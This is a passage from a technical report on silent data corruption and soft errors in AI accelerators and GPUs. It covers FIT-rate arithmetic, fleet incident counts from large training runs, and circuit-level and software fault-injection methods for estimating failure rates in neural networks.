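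Running a program for longer raises the probability of a fault, but not the hourly rate. If it runs for twice as long on the same circuits, twice as many neutrons hit them and cause twice as many errors. If it instead uses twice as many circuits at once, the hourly rate doubles. For GPU arithmetic, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate how many circuits are busy by multiplying the share of the GPU's thread capacity that is active by the number of instructions the GPU completes per clock cycle, both measured with a profiling tool.

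### From a rate to a probability

The chain rule needs a probability, so the engineer has to convert a rate of $\lambda$ faults per hour into the chance of at least one fault in a period of $t$ hours. Divide the period into $n$ equal slices, each so short that two faults in one slice are practically impossible. The chance of a fault in any one slice is $\lambda t / n$. If the slices are independent, the chance that none of them contains a fault is

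$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^n,$$

which approaches $e^{-\lambda t}$ as $n$ grows. The chance of at least one fault is therefore

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} = \lambda t - \frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2} + \dots$$

When $\lambda t$ is small, the first term is much larger than the rest, so $P \approx \lambda t$. This overestimates $P$ by a fraction of about $\lambda t / 2$.

For a rate of 1,000 FIT:

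| Period | $\lambda t$ | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| One inference of 10 milliseconds | $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| One chip for a year | 0.00876 | 0.00872 |
| 10,000 chips for a year | 87.6 | Practically 1 |

In the last row, 87.6 is clearly not a probability, but it is still the expected number of faults.

The derivation assumes that the rate is constant and that a fault in one slice doesn't make a fault in the next more likely. This assumption fits particle strikes well but not defective chips. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud operator's tests. On some of the faulty machines, errors came in spikes separated by long stretches of correct results. On the two worst machines, errors peaked in the first few training steps,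 perhaps because starting a training run puts a heavier load on the system. As with the two fleets of chips earlier, this clustering makes the exponential formula overestimate the chance of at least one error in a given hour.

### What large operators have counted

The most widely cited field figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, and 47 of those stops were planned. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected stops (1.4%) to silent data corruption, which the paper classes as a suspected hardware issue.

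The 1.4% is a share of interruptions, so it depends on how often other causes interrupt the run. If Meta had fixed half of its network problems, the share would have risen even if the chips were the same. The percentage is also easy to apply to the wrong total. Zheng and colleagues describe the same run as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, with about 1.4% of these failures due to silent corruption. But 54 days divided by 2.78 hours is 466, which is the number of all interruptions, including software bugs and planned maintenance.

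A newer figure from Meta looks worse. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 unexpected interruptions (5.5%) in a job with about 32,000 GPUs fell under "numerics/silent data corruption". This category is broader, since it includes runs that stopped because a result became "not a number". Meta had also reduced other kinds of GPU failure by then, which raises the share of the remaining kinds. The 37 interruptions came from only seven servers, so they are a poor guide to the number of separate faults. In one case, engineers traced the problem to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

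Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one silent-corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Llama 3 had one about every nine days, but comparing the two rates means little without knowing how many chips Google used.

The clearest figures for faults per GPU-hour come from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a detector that ran inside the company's training jobs. Training often computes the same intermediate result twice to save memory, and Aegis compares the two versions. It also calculates checksums for a sample of matrix multiplications and repeats any calculation that looks suspicious. In 35 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 10,000 GPUs running for nearly five months, Aegis confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three had caused a visible training failure.

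Dividing each count by the operating time puts these figures on a common scale:

| Evidence | Events | Approximate GPU-hours | Rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 interruptions | 21 million | 290 FIT |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 37 interruptions | 57 million | 650 FIT |
| Lei and colleagues, all incidents | 18 incidents | 35 million | 510 FIT |
| Lei and colleagues, visible failures only | 3 incidents | 35 million | 86 FIT |

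(The 57 million is a reconstruction from the job's average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server.)

Three of the four rates are within a factor of about two of each other, but this agreement is probably partly coincidence. Meta counted interruptions, while ByteDance counted wrong calculations, most of which caused no interruption. If ByteDance had used Meta's method, it might have reported a rate closer to 86 FIT.

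All of these counts are probably too low. ByteDance checked only a sample of matrix multiplications, to keep the slowdown under 1%, and other tests found one more defective GPU in a part of the network that Aegis didn't cover. Lei and colleagues say they can't rule out further undetected cases. Ordinary screening would have found fewer faults. When Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known faults, the tests caught two. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests miss over 60% of defective GPUs.

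A fleet's rate also changes as the operator removes bad chips. Aegis found 13 of its 18 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. If both halves had the same number of GPU-hours, the rate fell from about 740 FIT to 290 FIT. New hardware can raise the rate again. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that silent corruption was one of several new problems that appeared at scale when Meta began training on AMD's MI350X GPUs. The overall rate of training failures on these GPUs has since fallen by more than half from its peak. An engineer who uses another fleet's figure therefore needs to know which chips it covers and how long they had been in service.

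### Separating transient faults from defects

Most fleet counts mix transient and permanent faults, because an operator who sees one wrong result usually can't tell which kind caused it. Lei and colleagues reproduced each of their 18 incidents on the GPU where it had occurred, so they classified all of them as permanent.

Finding no transient faults in 35 million GPU-hours puts a rough ceiling on their rate. By the exponential formula, a rate of 86 FIT would have given a 95% chance of at least one fault in that time. The rate of transient errors that Aegis could detect is therefore probably below 86 FIT. This ceiling doesn't apply to errors in calculations that Aegis didn't check, or to strikes that ECC corrected or that had no effect.

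The general view is that defects cause most silent corruption in data centres. Altenbernd and colleagues call corruption from transient faults comparatively rare at ground level. Meta puts the historical figure for bit flips from soft errors at one fault per million devices, but this can't be converted to FIT without a time period.

Trying to reproduce a fault does not always reveal whether it is transient, however. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that had failed a diagnostic test for a memory fault, and it then passed every test. The same fault returned a month later. Had the team stopped testing after the restart, they might have called the fault transient. In another case, a single bit flipped in a GPU's main memory without triggering ECC, although ECC should correct such errors. Treating protected memory as free of silent errors is therefore an approximation for defective chips, even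 if it works well for particle strikes.

### Why a defect rate is not a fault rate

Large operators, including Meta, Google and Alibaba, have reported that about one CPU in 1,000 silently corrupts data. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, note that no public data show how often these chips produce a wrong result. Their own data from Meta's fleet count a CPU as faulty if it corrupts a result even once, in testing or in normal use, so a chip that has been wrong once in six years counts the same as one that is wrong every minute.

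To get from defective chips to wrong results, Chatzopoulos and colleagues use a chain of factors that amounts to

$$\text{wrong results per hour} = c \times \lambda_{\text{bad}} \times \frac{1}{T} \times P_{\text{SDC}}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of chips, $\lambda_{\text{bad}}$ is the fraction that are defective (not a rate, despite the symbol), $T$ is the length of one program run in hours, and $P_{\text{SDC}}$ is the chance that a run on a defective chip produces a wrong output without reporting an error.

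The last factor varies enormously. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly replayed the work that had exposed each of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Some GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, while others did so in as few as one in 100 million. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 chips are defective, and each chip runs a one-minute program around the clock. With that same defect rate of one in 1,000, the company would get 6,000 wrong results an hour if all the defective chips were of the worst kind, but only about one every two years if they were all of the mildest kind.

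How often a faulty machine makes errors depends on the program it runs as well as on its chip. Of the 15 faulty machines that Ma and colleagues tested, three made no errors in one of the training set-ups. Among the machines that made errors in the forward pass of the attention layers, a core part of a language model, the share of wrong values ranged from about 6 in 100 billion to 3 in 100.

Chatzopoulos and colleagues estimated $P_{\text{SDC}}$ by simulating about 225,000 faulty CPUs, each with one logic gate stuck at 0 or 1. They consider the estimate an upper bound because many real defects show up only some of the time. Meta keeps its exact defect rates confidential, so the paper gives only relative figures for CPU designs and circuits. One CPU design had about 1.6 times the corruption rate of another when both had the same fraction of defective chips.

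A defect rate also doesn't specify a time period. If one chip in 1,000 becomes defective over five years of service, new defects appear at a rate of about 23 FIT, but this is not the rate of wrong results. How long a defect goes unnoticed depends on the testing. Meta's more thorough test, Fleetscanner, takes machines out of service for minutes at a time and covers the fleet about every 60 days. A lighter test, Ripple, runs for milliseconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in about a week. Chatzopoulos and colleagues put their detection rates at about 93% and 77% of defects, respectively, but these figures can't account for defects that no test has ever triggered.

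An engineer can estimate the occurrence term for transient faults by scaling beam test results to the bits and circuits that the network uses and to the length of the run. For permanent faults, the engineer can start from the fraction of chips that are defective and the chance that the network uses the defective part.

The 510 FIT from ByteDance already excludes faults that were masked inside the circuit, because every incident that Aegis confirmed had produced a wrong intermediate result. Using it as the occurrence term and multiplying by an exposure term for raw circuit faults would therefore discount for that masking twice. If only 1% of raw faults produce a wrong intermediate result, the estimate would be a hundred times too low.

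## Circuit-level simulation of how faults spread

Engineers simulate the circuit to find out what share of raw circuit faults produce a wrong result. The simulation tracks every stored bit from one clock cycle to the next, so engineers can see where a fault disappears inside the chip, which they can rarely do on finished hardware.

### What the simulator models

At the register-transfer level (RTL), a chip design consists of registers and rules for what each register should hold after the next clock tick. A register is a row of flip-flops, small circuits that each hold one bit. A rule might be "add the product of these two registers to that one". The rule doesn't specify which logic gates do the adding. A synthesis program translates the rules into a netlist, which lists the gates and the wires between them. Gate-level simulation runs this netlist.

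The level of detail in the circuit description limits which faults an engineer can inject. RTL is enough for a particle strike on a flip-flop. The simulator runs normally up to a random clock cycle, inverts one bit and carries on. But if the RTL specifies only that two numbers are multiplied, it doesn't include the wires inside the multiplier, so the engineer can't simulate one of them being stuck at 0. To study such a defect, the engineer needs the netlist and holds one wire at 0 or 1 for the whole run.

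The point at which the engineer compares the run with the fault-free one matters a lot, because an error in one layer's output may disappear before the final label. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* gives an example from a particle-physics experiment, where a neural network helps decide in real time which collisions to record. The team looked for stalls, time-outs and unreadable output. With the existing checks, which covered one block and the final output, the simulated design ran for 110 microseconds on average before a failure. When the team reanalysed the same simulations and also watched the connections between stages, the average fell to 44 microseconds. (The simulated fault rate was far above the real one, so only the comparison is meaningful.)

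### Why the simulations stay small

Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) report in *Thales* that RTL simulation is roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running the same network in software. An inference that takes 10 milliseconds in software would take between 100 seconds and 17 minutes, and the engineer has to repeat the simulation for every fault and every test image.

Simulating a whole chip can take even longer. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) simulated a complete chip design running just the first convolution layer of ResNet-50. One pass took from 29 minutes to more than six hours, depending on the size of the accelerator's array. Even at 29 minutes per pass, simulating 500 faults one after another would take ten days for one layer and one image.

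Testing every possible fault is practical only for tiny workloads. Tyagi and colleagues did it for one artificial convolution layer, flipping every flip-flop in every clock cycle in turn. This took 2.629 billion simulations and 216,000 CPU-hours, or about 0.3 CPU-seconds per simulation. The particle-physics team estimated that injecting one fault per run into each of its design's 211,245 signals would take 488 days, even with many simulations running in parallel, so they injected many faults into each run instead. Almost every run on the full design then failed, so the results can help rank the parts of the design but don't give the probability that a single fault causes a failure.

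Most researchers therefore simulate a small circuit, a few layers or a short test program. Others simulate only the affected part of the chip in detail and run the rest of the network as ordinary software.

### How often an error spreads and how large it is

*Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2024) separately measures how often a flipped bit reaches the output and how large the resulting error is. A systolic array is a grid of multiply-accumulate units that pass data to their neighbours at every clock tick. In this design, the weights stay in place while activations and partial sums move through the grid. Weights and activations have 8 bits, but the sums need 32. A rounding block then shifts each sum to the right, which divides it by a power of two, and clips the result to the 8-bit range before the circuit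 applies ReLU.

These last steps mask many faults. Suppose the shift divides by 128 (an invented figure). A flip in a bit worth 8 changes the output by a sixteenth of a step, which rounding usually removes, while a flip in a bit worth 4,096 changes it by 32 steps. A flip in a bit worth a million pushes the sum far out of range, but clipping and ReLU keep the output between 0 and 127, so the error can't exceed 127 steps.

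The team simulated arrays of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 units, containing from 352 to 4,648 flip-flops. They passed data through the circuit 10 million times, flipping one random bit each time. The inputs were random numbers with roughly the distribution found in typical networks.

The two measurements ranked the registers differently. Errors in the 8-bit registers after ReLU went straight to the output but were usually small. Errors in the 32-bit registers that hold the sums reached the output much less often but were the largest, and these registers also contained most of the flip-flops. The team therefore recommends protecting the 32-bit registers first.

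Array size also mattered, because a faulty register that passes activations from column to column can corrupt more outputs in a larger array, which makes it more likely that at least one wrong value gets past ReLU.

In these registers, faults that change the output more often tend to cause smaller errors, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the earlier example with exponent and mantissa flips. If larger errors are more likely to be harmful, an engineer who averaged exposure and severity separately across these registers would probably overestimate the harm rate.

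However, this experiment measured the size of errors, not their severity, since it had no network and no labels. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the injections while the accelerator ran three small image classifiers. They separately counted faults that changed the label and faults that changed only the class scores. The exposure term is the sum of the probabilities of these two outcomes, and the severity term is the probability of a changed label divided by that sum.

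For the most vulnerable register, the probability that a flip changed the label was:

| Network | Images | Accuracy without faults | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | Handwritten digits | 96.9% | About 25% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 98.6% | About 2.5% |
| LeNet | Small colour photographs | 70.8% | Up to 30% |

The probability of a harmless change in the scores fell only slightly between the two digit classifiers, so much of the tenfold difference comes from severity. The registers for pooling, a step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, are an extreme case. On the smallest array running LeNet on digits, almost 18% of flips in these registers changed the scores, but practically none changed the label.

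The team attributes LeNet's higher rate on photographs to its lower accuracy, since a less certain network has smaller gaps between its top scores. This is plausible, but the two versions of LeNet also differ in their images and input channels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. Whatever the cause, a severity estimate from one network could be wrong by a factor of ten for another network on the same circuit.

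### From flipped bits to a failure rate

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) describes a way to turn such results into a failure rate for a whole accelerator without simulating the whole network at RTL. Most flip-flops in an accelerator hold a value that also exists in the software, such as an input, a weight or a partial sum. The accelerator also follows a fixed schedule, so an engineer can work out from the design which outputs a corrupted flip-flop will affect.

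The team applied this method to NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from NVIDIA. In their configuration, a corrupted input next to the multipliers feeds 16 of them and corrupts 16 outputs, while a bit flip in a partial sum corrupts only one. If an input is corrupted on its way into the on-chip memory, every output that uses it is wrong. An engineer can reproduce each of these patterns in software and run the rest of the network at normal speed.

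In simplified notation, the formula for the accelerator's failure rate is

$$\text{FIT} = R \times N \times \sum_r t_r \sum_c s_c \, (1 - I_{c,r}) \, (1 - M_{c,r}).$$

$R$ is the raw fault rate of one flip-flop, and $N$ is the number of flip-flops. $t_r$ is the share of the running time spent on layer $r$, and $s_c$ is the share of flip-flops in category $c$, such as those holding weights. $I_{c,r}$ is the probability that a flip-flop in category $c$ is idle during layer $r$. $M_{c,r}$ is the probability that a fault in an active flip-flop is masked, meaning that it changes the final output too little to count or not at all. The last factor, $1 - M_{c,r}$, is a harm rate that combines exposure and severity.

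In this formula, a small group of flip-flops can dominate the result. In NVDLA, 37.9% of the flip-flops hold outputs and partial sums. Another 11.3% are global-control flip-flops, which store settings such as the layer size or track the next memory address. He and colleagues assume that a fault in an active global-control flip-flop always causes a failure.

Suppose the chip has a million flip-flops, each is idle half the time, and 1% of faults in active output flip-flops cause a failure. (These three figures are invented.) At the study's raw rate of 600 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops, the whole chip has about 72 raw faults per billion hours. The output flip-flops contribute 0.14 FIT to the failure rate, and global control 4.

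To check the method, the team injected 60,000 faults into single layers at RTL. About five in six had no effect on the layer's output. Of the rest, 8,262 were in flip-flops that hold data, and the software version reproduced every wrong value exactly. Another 138 were in local control, such as the bit that marks one multiplier's output as valid. For these, the method correctly identified the affected output but gave it a random wrong value. The assumption about global control was slightly pessimistic, since about 9.5% of global control faults were masked. The team didn't check the final failure rates against RTL, a check they estimate would have taken more than 100 million CPU-hours.

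They then ran 46 million injections in software and estimated a failure rate of 9.5 FIT for Yolo, a network that detects objects in images. A run counted as a failure if it timed out or its precision score differed from the fault-free score by more than 10%. The team allotted the accelerator's flip-flops 0.2 FIT of the 10 FIT car-safety limit because they take up about 2% of the chipset's area. Yolo's estimated rate was almost fifty times that allowance. The image classifiers in the study also exceeded 0.2 FIT, even with perfect protection for global control.

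Area is a poor guide to vulnerability, although the allowance is conventionally assigned by area. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, studied a small commercial accelerator used in devices such as wearables and security cameras. They injected over two million faults at RTL for each of three networks (two image classifiers and a speech recogniser). The block that directs data to and from the multipliers was the most vulnerable. The block that applies activation functions is almost the same size, but faults there caused far fewer wrong results, probably because the activation function and the later layers mask many of them.

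Faults can also start in logic gates, where a strike causes a brief glitch that does damage only if a flip-flop captures it at the next clock tick. Tyagi and colleagues estimated an upper bound for this effect by raising the fault rate of each flip-flop, which lowered the estimated reliability of every block. Most studies flip only stored bits, so they leave these faults out.

The Ethos-U55 paper is inconsistent about its main result. Its introduction puts the rate of silent data corruption below $0.1 \times 10^{-15}$ per inference, while its results section puts it at or above that level for every version of the chip. The results section is probably correct, because the paper concludes that all four versions fail to meet their limits, and a rate below $0.1 \times 10^{-15}$ would meet the limit for the smallest version. A partly protected version still had a rate of about $0.3 \times 10^{-15}$,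 which also supports the higher figure.

### Why the two failure rates look so different

A rate of 9.5 FIT and a rate of about $10^{-16}$ per inference seem to have little in common, but most of the difference comes from the units and the assumptions:

| | He and colleagues | Tyagi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Failures per billion hours | Probability per inference |
| Raw rate per megabyte of flip-flops | 600 FIT | 50 FIT at 16 nanometres, 10 FIT at 7 |
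| What counts as a failure | Wrong output, time-out, or any fault in active global control | Changed label or worse speech transcript; crashes left out |
| Allowance | 0.2 FIT | 0.12 to 0.27 FIT, depending on the chip's size |

Comparing the two results requires knowing how long an inference takes. Tyagi and colleagues give 0.3 milliseconds, but their conversion of 0.12 FIT into $0.1 \times 10^{-15}$ per inference is correct only if an inference takes 3 milliseconds. A rate of $10^{-16}$ per inference is therefore 0.12 FIT at 3 milliseconds and 1.2 FIT at 0.3 milliseconds. With the raw rate of 50 FIT per megabyte instead of 600, the 9.5 FIT for NVDLA would fall to about 0.8 FIT, between those values.

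The NVDLA figure would fall further if time-outs and global control were excluded, but the two studies shouldn't match exactly because their circuits and networks also differ.

This agreement may be partly luck. The Ethos-U55 paper gives about $10^{-18}$ as the chance that one flip-flop flips during one clock cycle. At 50 FIT per megabyte, that is in fact the chance per second, and at a billion clock cycles per second the chance per cycle is a billion times smaller. The absolute rates are therefore less reliable than the comparisons between blocks, where a shared scaling error would cancel out. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the choice of raw rate. The figure of 600 FIT per megabyte comes from tests of flip-flops made in an older 40-nanometre process. It equals about $7 \times 10^{-5}$ FIT per bit, roughly 70 times the highest figure that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite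 for a bit of cache memory.

### What permanent faults do to the data

All of these studies inject brief faults, but most of the silent corruption that data centres report comes from defects. Tung and colleagues simulated defects at gate level in a data-centre GPU, reduced from more than a hundred processing units to two. They ran 63 micro-benchmarks, short programs that each perform one operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, in one number format. In each simulation, one point in the circuit was stuck at 0 or 1. The simulations took over three million simulator hours.

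The team classed a run as a hang if it took more than twice as long as the fault-free run, and as a detected error if the GPU raised an exception. Otherwise they compared the output memory with that of the fault-free run and counted any difference as silent data corruption. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption and 28,000 in a hang or a detected error.

The silent cases contained about 600 million corrupted values:

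| What the value became | Share of corrupted values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |

These percentages are shares of values, not of faults. The average silent case corrupted about 24,000 values, and a fault in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of one processing unit's output, so a few such faults can affect the percentages more than many small ones. A check for infinities could also catch more than 1.01% of the silent cases, because a single infinity among thousands of wrong values would reveal the problem. The team doesn't report how many silent cases contained at least one infinity.

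The large share of zeros may partly be due to the test setup. The output memory initially held zeros, and a control fault that stops a calculation leaves them there. In a running network, the same memory might still hold results from an earlier layer, and the fault would leave those instead.

Fewer than 40% of the other ordinary numbers had just one flipped bit. The lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, which the team attributes to the simpler logic that handles exponents. The wrong values also appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address. GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that share hardware, so one faulty path can affect several threads in each group.

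Many fault-injection tools flip one random bit in one random value. This is unrealistic for permanent faults in a GPU. Such a flip almost never turns a value into zero. In FP16, it hits the exponent in nearly a third of cases, although the gate-level results suggest that exponent flips are comparatively rare. It also corrupts only one value, while a real defect may corrupt thousands.

Simulating too many exponent flips makes individual errors too large, while corrupting only a single value makes the total damage too small, so no fixed correction factor can repair the estimate. Tung and colleagues suggest that tools instead draw the type of corruption, the number and position of flipped bits, and the spacing in memory from distributions measured at gate level. These distributions should match the number format and, ideally, the faulty hardware unit, because control faults mostly produce zeros,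 while faults in the data buffers mostly produce other wrong numbers.

Flipping one bit can accurately simulate a brief fault if the software then recalculates only the outputs that the hardware would have computed using the flipped bit, as He and colleagues did. Without this step, they underestimated NVDLA's failure rate by up to 25 times. Defective CPUs appear to behave differently from GPUs, since 72% to 98% of the bit-flip corruptions in a study of Alibaba's data centres, cited by Tung and colleagues, involved one bit.

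Even at under 40%, single-bit flips can still be more common than flips of any other number of bits. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi and colleagues collected more than 6,000 error patterns from simulated defects in an H100. When they replayed these patterns while training language models, they gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit ones.

The gate-level results cover only faults that leave a point in the circuit stuck at 0 or 1, not defects that delay a signal. The team argues that both kinds of defect spread along the same paths and so leave similar patterns, but didn't test this. The micro-benchmarks have no layers after the faulty operation that could mask an error, and they produce no label or answer to judge.

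The share of runs that ended in silent corruption can't serve as an exposure term either. To save time, the team removed fault sites that the test inputs couldn't reach before running the simulations. In one typical benchmark, this reduced the number of sites from 6,925 to 1,507. If 20% of the remaining sites caused silent corruption (an invented figure), the share among all the original sites would be 4.4%, assuming the removed sites had no effect. A network that uses the circuit differently might also reach some of the removed sites.

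## Simulating hardware faults inside a full run of the network

Simulating a whole chip bit by bit is too slow for a full network, but a single brief fault affects only a small part of the computation. The method in *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* therefore runs the network normally on an ordinary processor, then changes only the numbers that the fault would have changed. The engineer needs a description of how the accelerator divides up the work, but not the accelerator itself.

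A network's code usually multiplies matrices by calling a function in a shared library through an application programming interface (API). The hardware manufacturer usually writes that function. Omland and colleagues replace it with one that also simulates a fault. Any program that uses the library can then run with simulated faults without changes to its own code.

### Correcting a normal matrix multiplication

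The engineer starts by modelling how the accelerator carries out the multiplication. In the earlier example, a chip with four arrays multiplies two 16×16 matrices, $A$ and $B$, in 4×4 blocks. Write $A_{mk}$ for the block in row $m$ and column $k$ of $A$, counting from 0. Each block of the result $C$ is a sum of four products:

$$C_{mn} = A_{m0}B_{0n} + A_{m1}B_{1n} + A_{m2}B_{2n} + A_{m3}B_{3n}.$$

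The array that handles the upper right quarter of $C$ computes four of these blocks. It adds one product to each of them before moving on to the next value of $k$. When $k = 2$, it takes these steps:

1. Add $A_{02}B_{22}$ to $C_{02}$.
2. Add $A_{02}B_{23}$ to $C_{03}$.
3. Add $A_{12}B_{22}$ to $C_{12}$.
4. Add $A_{12}B_{23}$ to $C_{13}$.

The engineer then works out which steps a fault can affect. The array's small caches hold one block of $A$ and two blocks of $B$. The array uses each cached block in two of the four steps and discards it before $k = 3$, so a flipped bit in a cached block affects at most two of the 16 result blocks. If the flip hits $B_{22}$ after step 1, only $C_{12}$ is wrong.

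To simulate that case, the program subtracts the true block product from the normal result and adds the corrupted one:

$$\tilde{C}_{12} = C_{12} - A_{12}B_{22} + A_{12}\tilde{B}_{22}.$$

The tilde marks a corrupted block. The paper prints $B_{23}$ here, which doesn't match its list of steps. If the flip turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, as in the earlier example, the correction adds 32,767.5 times an activation to each of the four numbers in one column of $C_{12}$ and doesn't change the other twelve.

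Simulating a fault that affects two blocks adds four block products to the 64 in the normal multiplication. Large multiplications in real networks involve thousands of block products, so the extra work is relatively small.

The corrected result may differ slightly from the chip's because floating-point addition rounds after every step, so the order of additions matters. The chip would have added the corrupted product third, not last. An engineer who needs the exact result can recompute the whole sum for the affected blocks.

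The program decides where the fault happens by counting the block operations in the whole inference and picking one at random. A layer with twice as many block operations therefore receives twice as many faults on average. This is realistic for particle strikes if every block operation takes the same time.

### The ResNet-50 test

Omland and colleagues built the method into oneDNN, a library of neural-network operations. They ran ResNet-50 on 24,800 ImageNet images for each of six accelerator designs, with one random bit flip in a cached FP16 value per image:

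| Block size | Cached blocks of $B$ | Block operations per inference | Accuracy change (percentage points) | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 4 | 117,216 | −1.12 | 11.0% |
| 32×32 | 2 | 117,216 | −1.05 | 3.3% |
| 16×16 | 4 | 994,368 | −1.07 | 1.2% |
| 16×16 | 2 | 994,368 | −0.92 | 0.5% |
| 8×8 | 4 | 7,923,456 | −0.96 | 0.1% |
| 8×8 | 2 | 7,923,456 | −0.76 | 0.0% |

One inference without a fault took 104 milliseconds on a desktop processor, so each design needed less than an hour. Omland and colleagues estimated that this was around 100,000 times faster than a full hardware simulation.

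Accuracy fell less with smaller blocks and fewer cached blocks, because the array uses each corrupted value for fewer outputs. One corrupted value can reach 128 outputs of the multiplication in the first design (32 in each of four blocks), but only 16 in the last. The accuracy loss shrank by only a third, perhaps because a single enormous value is often enough to change the label. With 24,800 images, each figure is uncertain by at least 0.1 percentage points, so the difference between 1.07 and 1.05 is meaningless, but the one between 1.12 and 0.76 is probably real.

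These figures are net changes in accuracy, not the share of outputs that changed. A drop of 1.12 points means 278 fewer correct labels, but the faults could have, for example, made 400 correct labels wrong and 122 wrong labels correct. The 1.12% is therefore a lower limit on how often a fault made a correct label wrong in this test, and it can't be split into an exposure term and a severity term.

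### From one inference to an hourly rate

Calculating a failure probability also requires the occurrence term. Omland and colleagues estimate it with the formula given earlier, $1 - \exp(-N \tau R)$, where $N$ is the number of block operations, $\tau$ is the time each one takes, and $R$ is the fault rate of one small cache.

The first design in the table needs 117,216 block operations. The paper gives no values for $\tau$ or $R$, so both values here are assumptions:

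- $\tau$ is 32 nanoseconds. A 32×32 grid of multipliers would take this long at a billion clock ticks per second if it processed one row per tick.
- $R$ is 1 FIT per cache. One array's cached blocks hold about 82,000 bits in this design. At a millionth of a FIT per bit, the upper figure for cache memory given earlier, they would have a rate of 0.08 FIT. At the rate for older flip-flops, it would be about 6 FIT.

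The block operations take 3.75 milliseconds of array time in total, or $1.04 \times 10^{-6}$ hours. At $10^{-9}$ faults per hour, this gives about $1.0 \times 10^{-15}$ faults per inference. Using 0.0112 as the harm rate gives about $1.2 \times 10^{-17}$ harmful outputs per inference. At 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, this is about $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$ harmful outputs per hour.

This equals 0.0013 FIT, nearly 8,000 times lower than the car-safety target of 10 FIT. But it covers only single-bit flips in the small caches. Manufacturing defects and faults in the multipliers and control circuits would add to it. The result is proportional to both assumed values, so a cache rate of 10 FIT would make it ten times as high.

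Omland and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the designs by risk, because the time per block operation depends on how each array is built. For example, the 8×8 design with four cached blocks needs 68 times as many block operations as the first design, but its caches hold a sixteenth as many bits. If its fault rate per cache is also a sixteenth as high, its rate of harmful outputs is about 10% lower than the first design's when each operation takes 8 nanoseconds, and about 13% higher when each takes 10 nanoseconds.

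### Simulating only the affected block in detail

The correction step requires the corrupted value. This is easy to determine for a flipped bit in a cache, but for a fault inside a multiplier it depends on the circuit. Omland and colleagues propose simulating the faulty circuit in such cases to compute the affected block operation. The simulation needs the correct running sum as input because an array may, for example, take a shortcut when the sum is zero. The program therefore has to recompute the sum step by step, which adds noticeable time for large matrices.

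In *HPC Hardware Design Reliability Benchmarking With HDFIT* (2023), Omland, Netti and colleagues built a tool that simulates faults in logic gates and traces their effects on the output of scientific programs. According to Intel's documentation, *The Hardware Design Fault Injection Toolkit (HDFIT)*, the tool adds a fault signal to every gate of a simulated array. The array computes one or more blocks of the result, and an ordinary library computes the rest.

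In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto and colleagues divide the work the same way for image classifiers. The network runs in ordinary software, and an RTL simulation of the array computes one block. This took only 6% longer on average than injecting faults in software alone. They also avoid HDFIT's extra signals. Many registers in a systolic array copy a neighbour's value at each clock tick, so corrupting that value just before the copy has the same effect as flipping a bit in the target register. In a test with identical inputs and faults, ENFOR-SA and HDFIT produced identical results.

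Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults into ten networks that use 8-bit integers. On average, 0.55% of the faults changed the top label. For ResNet-50 the figure was 0.34%, which isn't directly comparable with Omland's 1.12. They counted every changed label instead of the net change in accuracy, and their faults hit registers inside the array instead of caches. The number format also matters, because flipping a bit in an 8-bit integer can't produce an enormous value.

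Injecting faults only in software gave an average of 2.98%, more than five times the circuit-level estimate. The software estimate was about three times the circuit-level one for ResNet-50, but eleven times for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer. DeiT-T also looked the most vulnerable in software, while MobileNetV2 was the most vulnerable when the team simulated the array. A constant correction factor would therefore not fix the software estimates.

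The detailed simulation also includes control bits that don't exist in the software network. Each multiply-accumulate unit in the array has a bit that marks incoming data as valid. If it flips to 0, the unit skips one product. Another bit makes the unit take over the running sum from the unit above it. If this bit flips to 1 during the calculation, the unit loses its own sum. The bit then passes down the column and corrupts the units below, so a fault in the top rows does the most damage.

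### Permanent faults and scheduling

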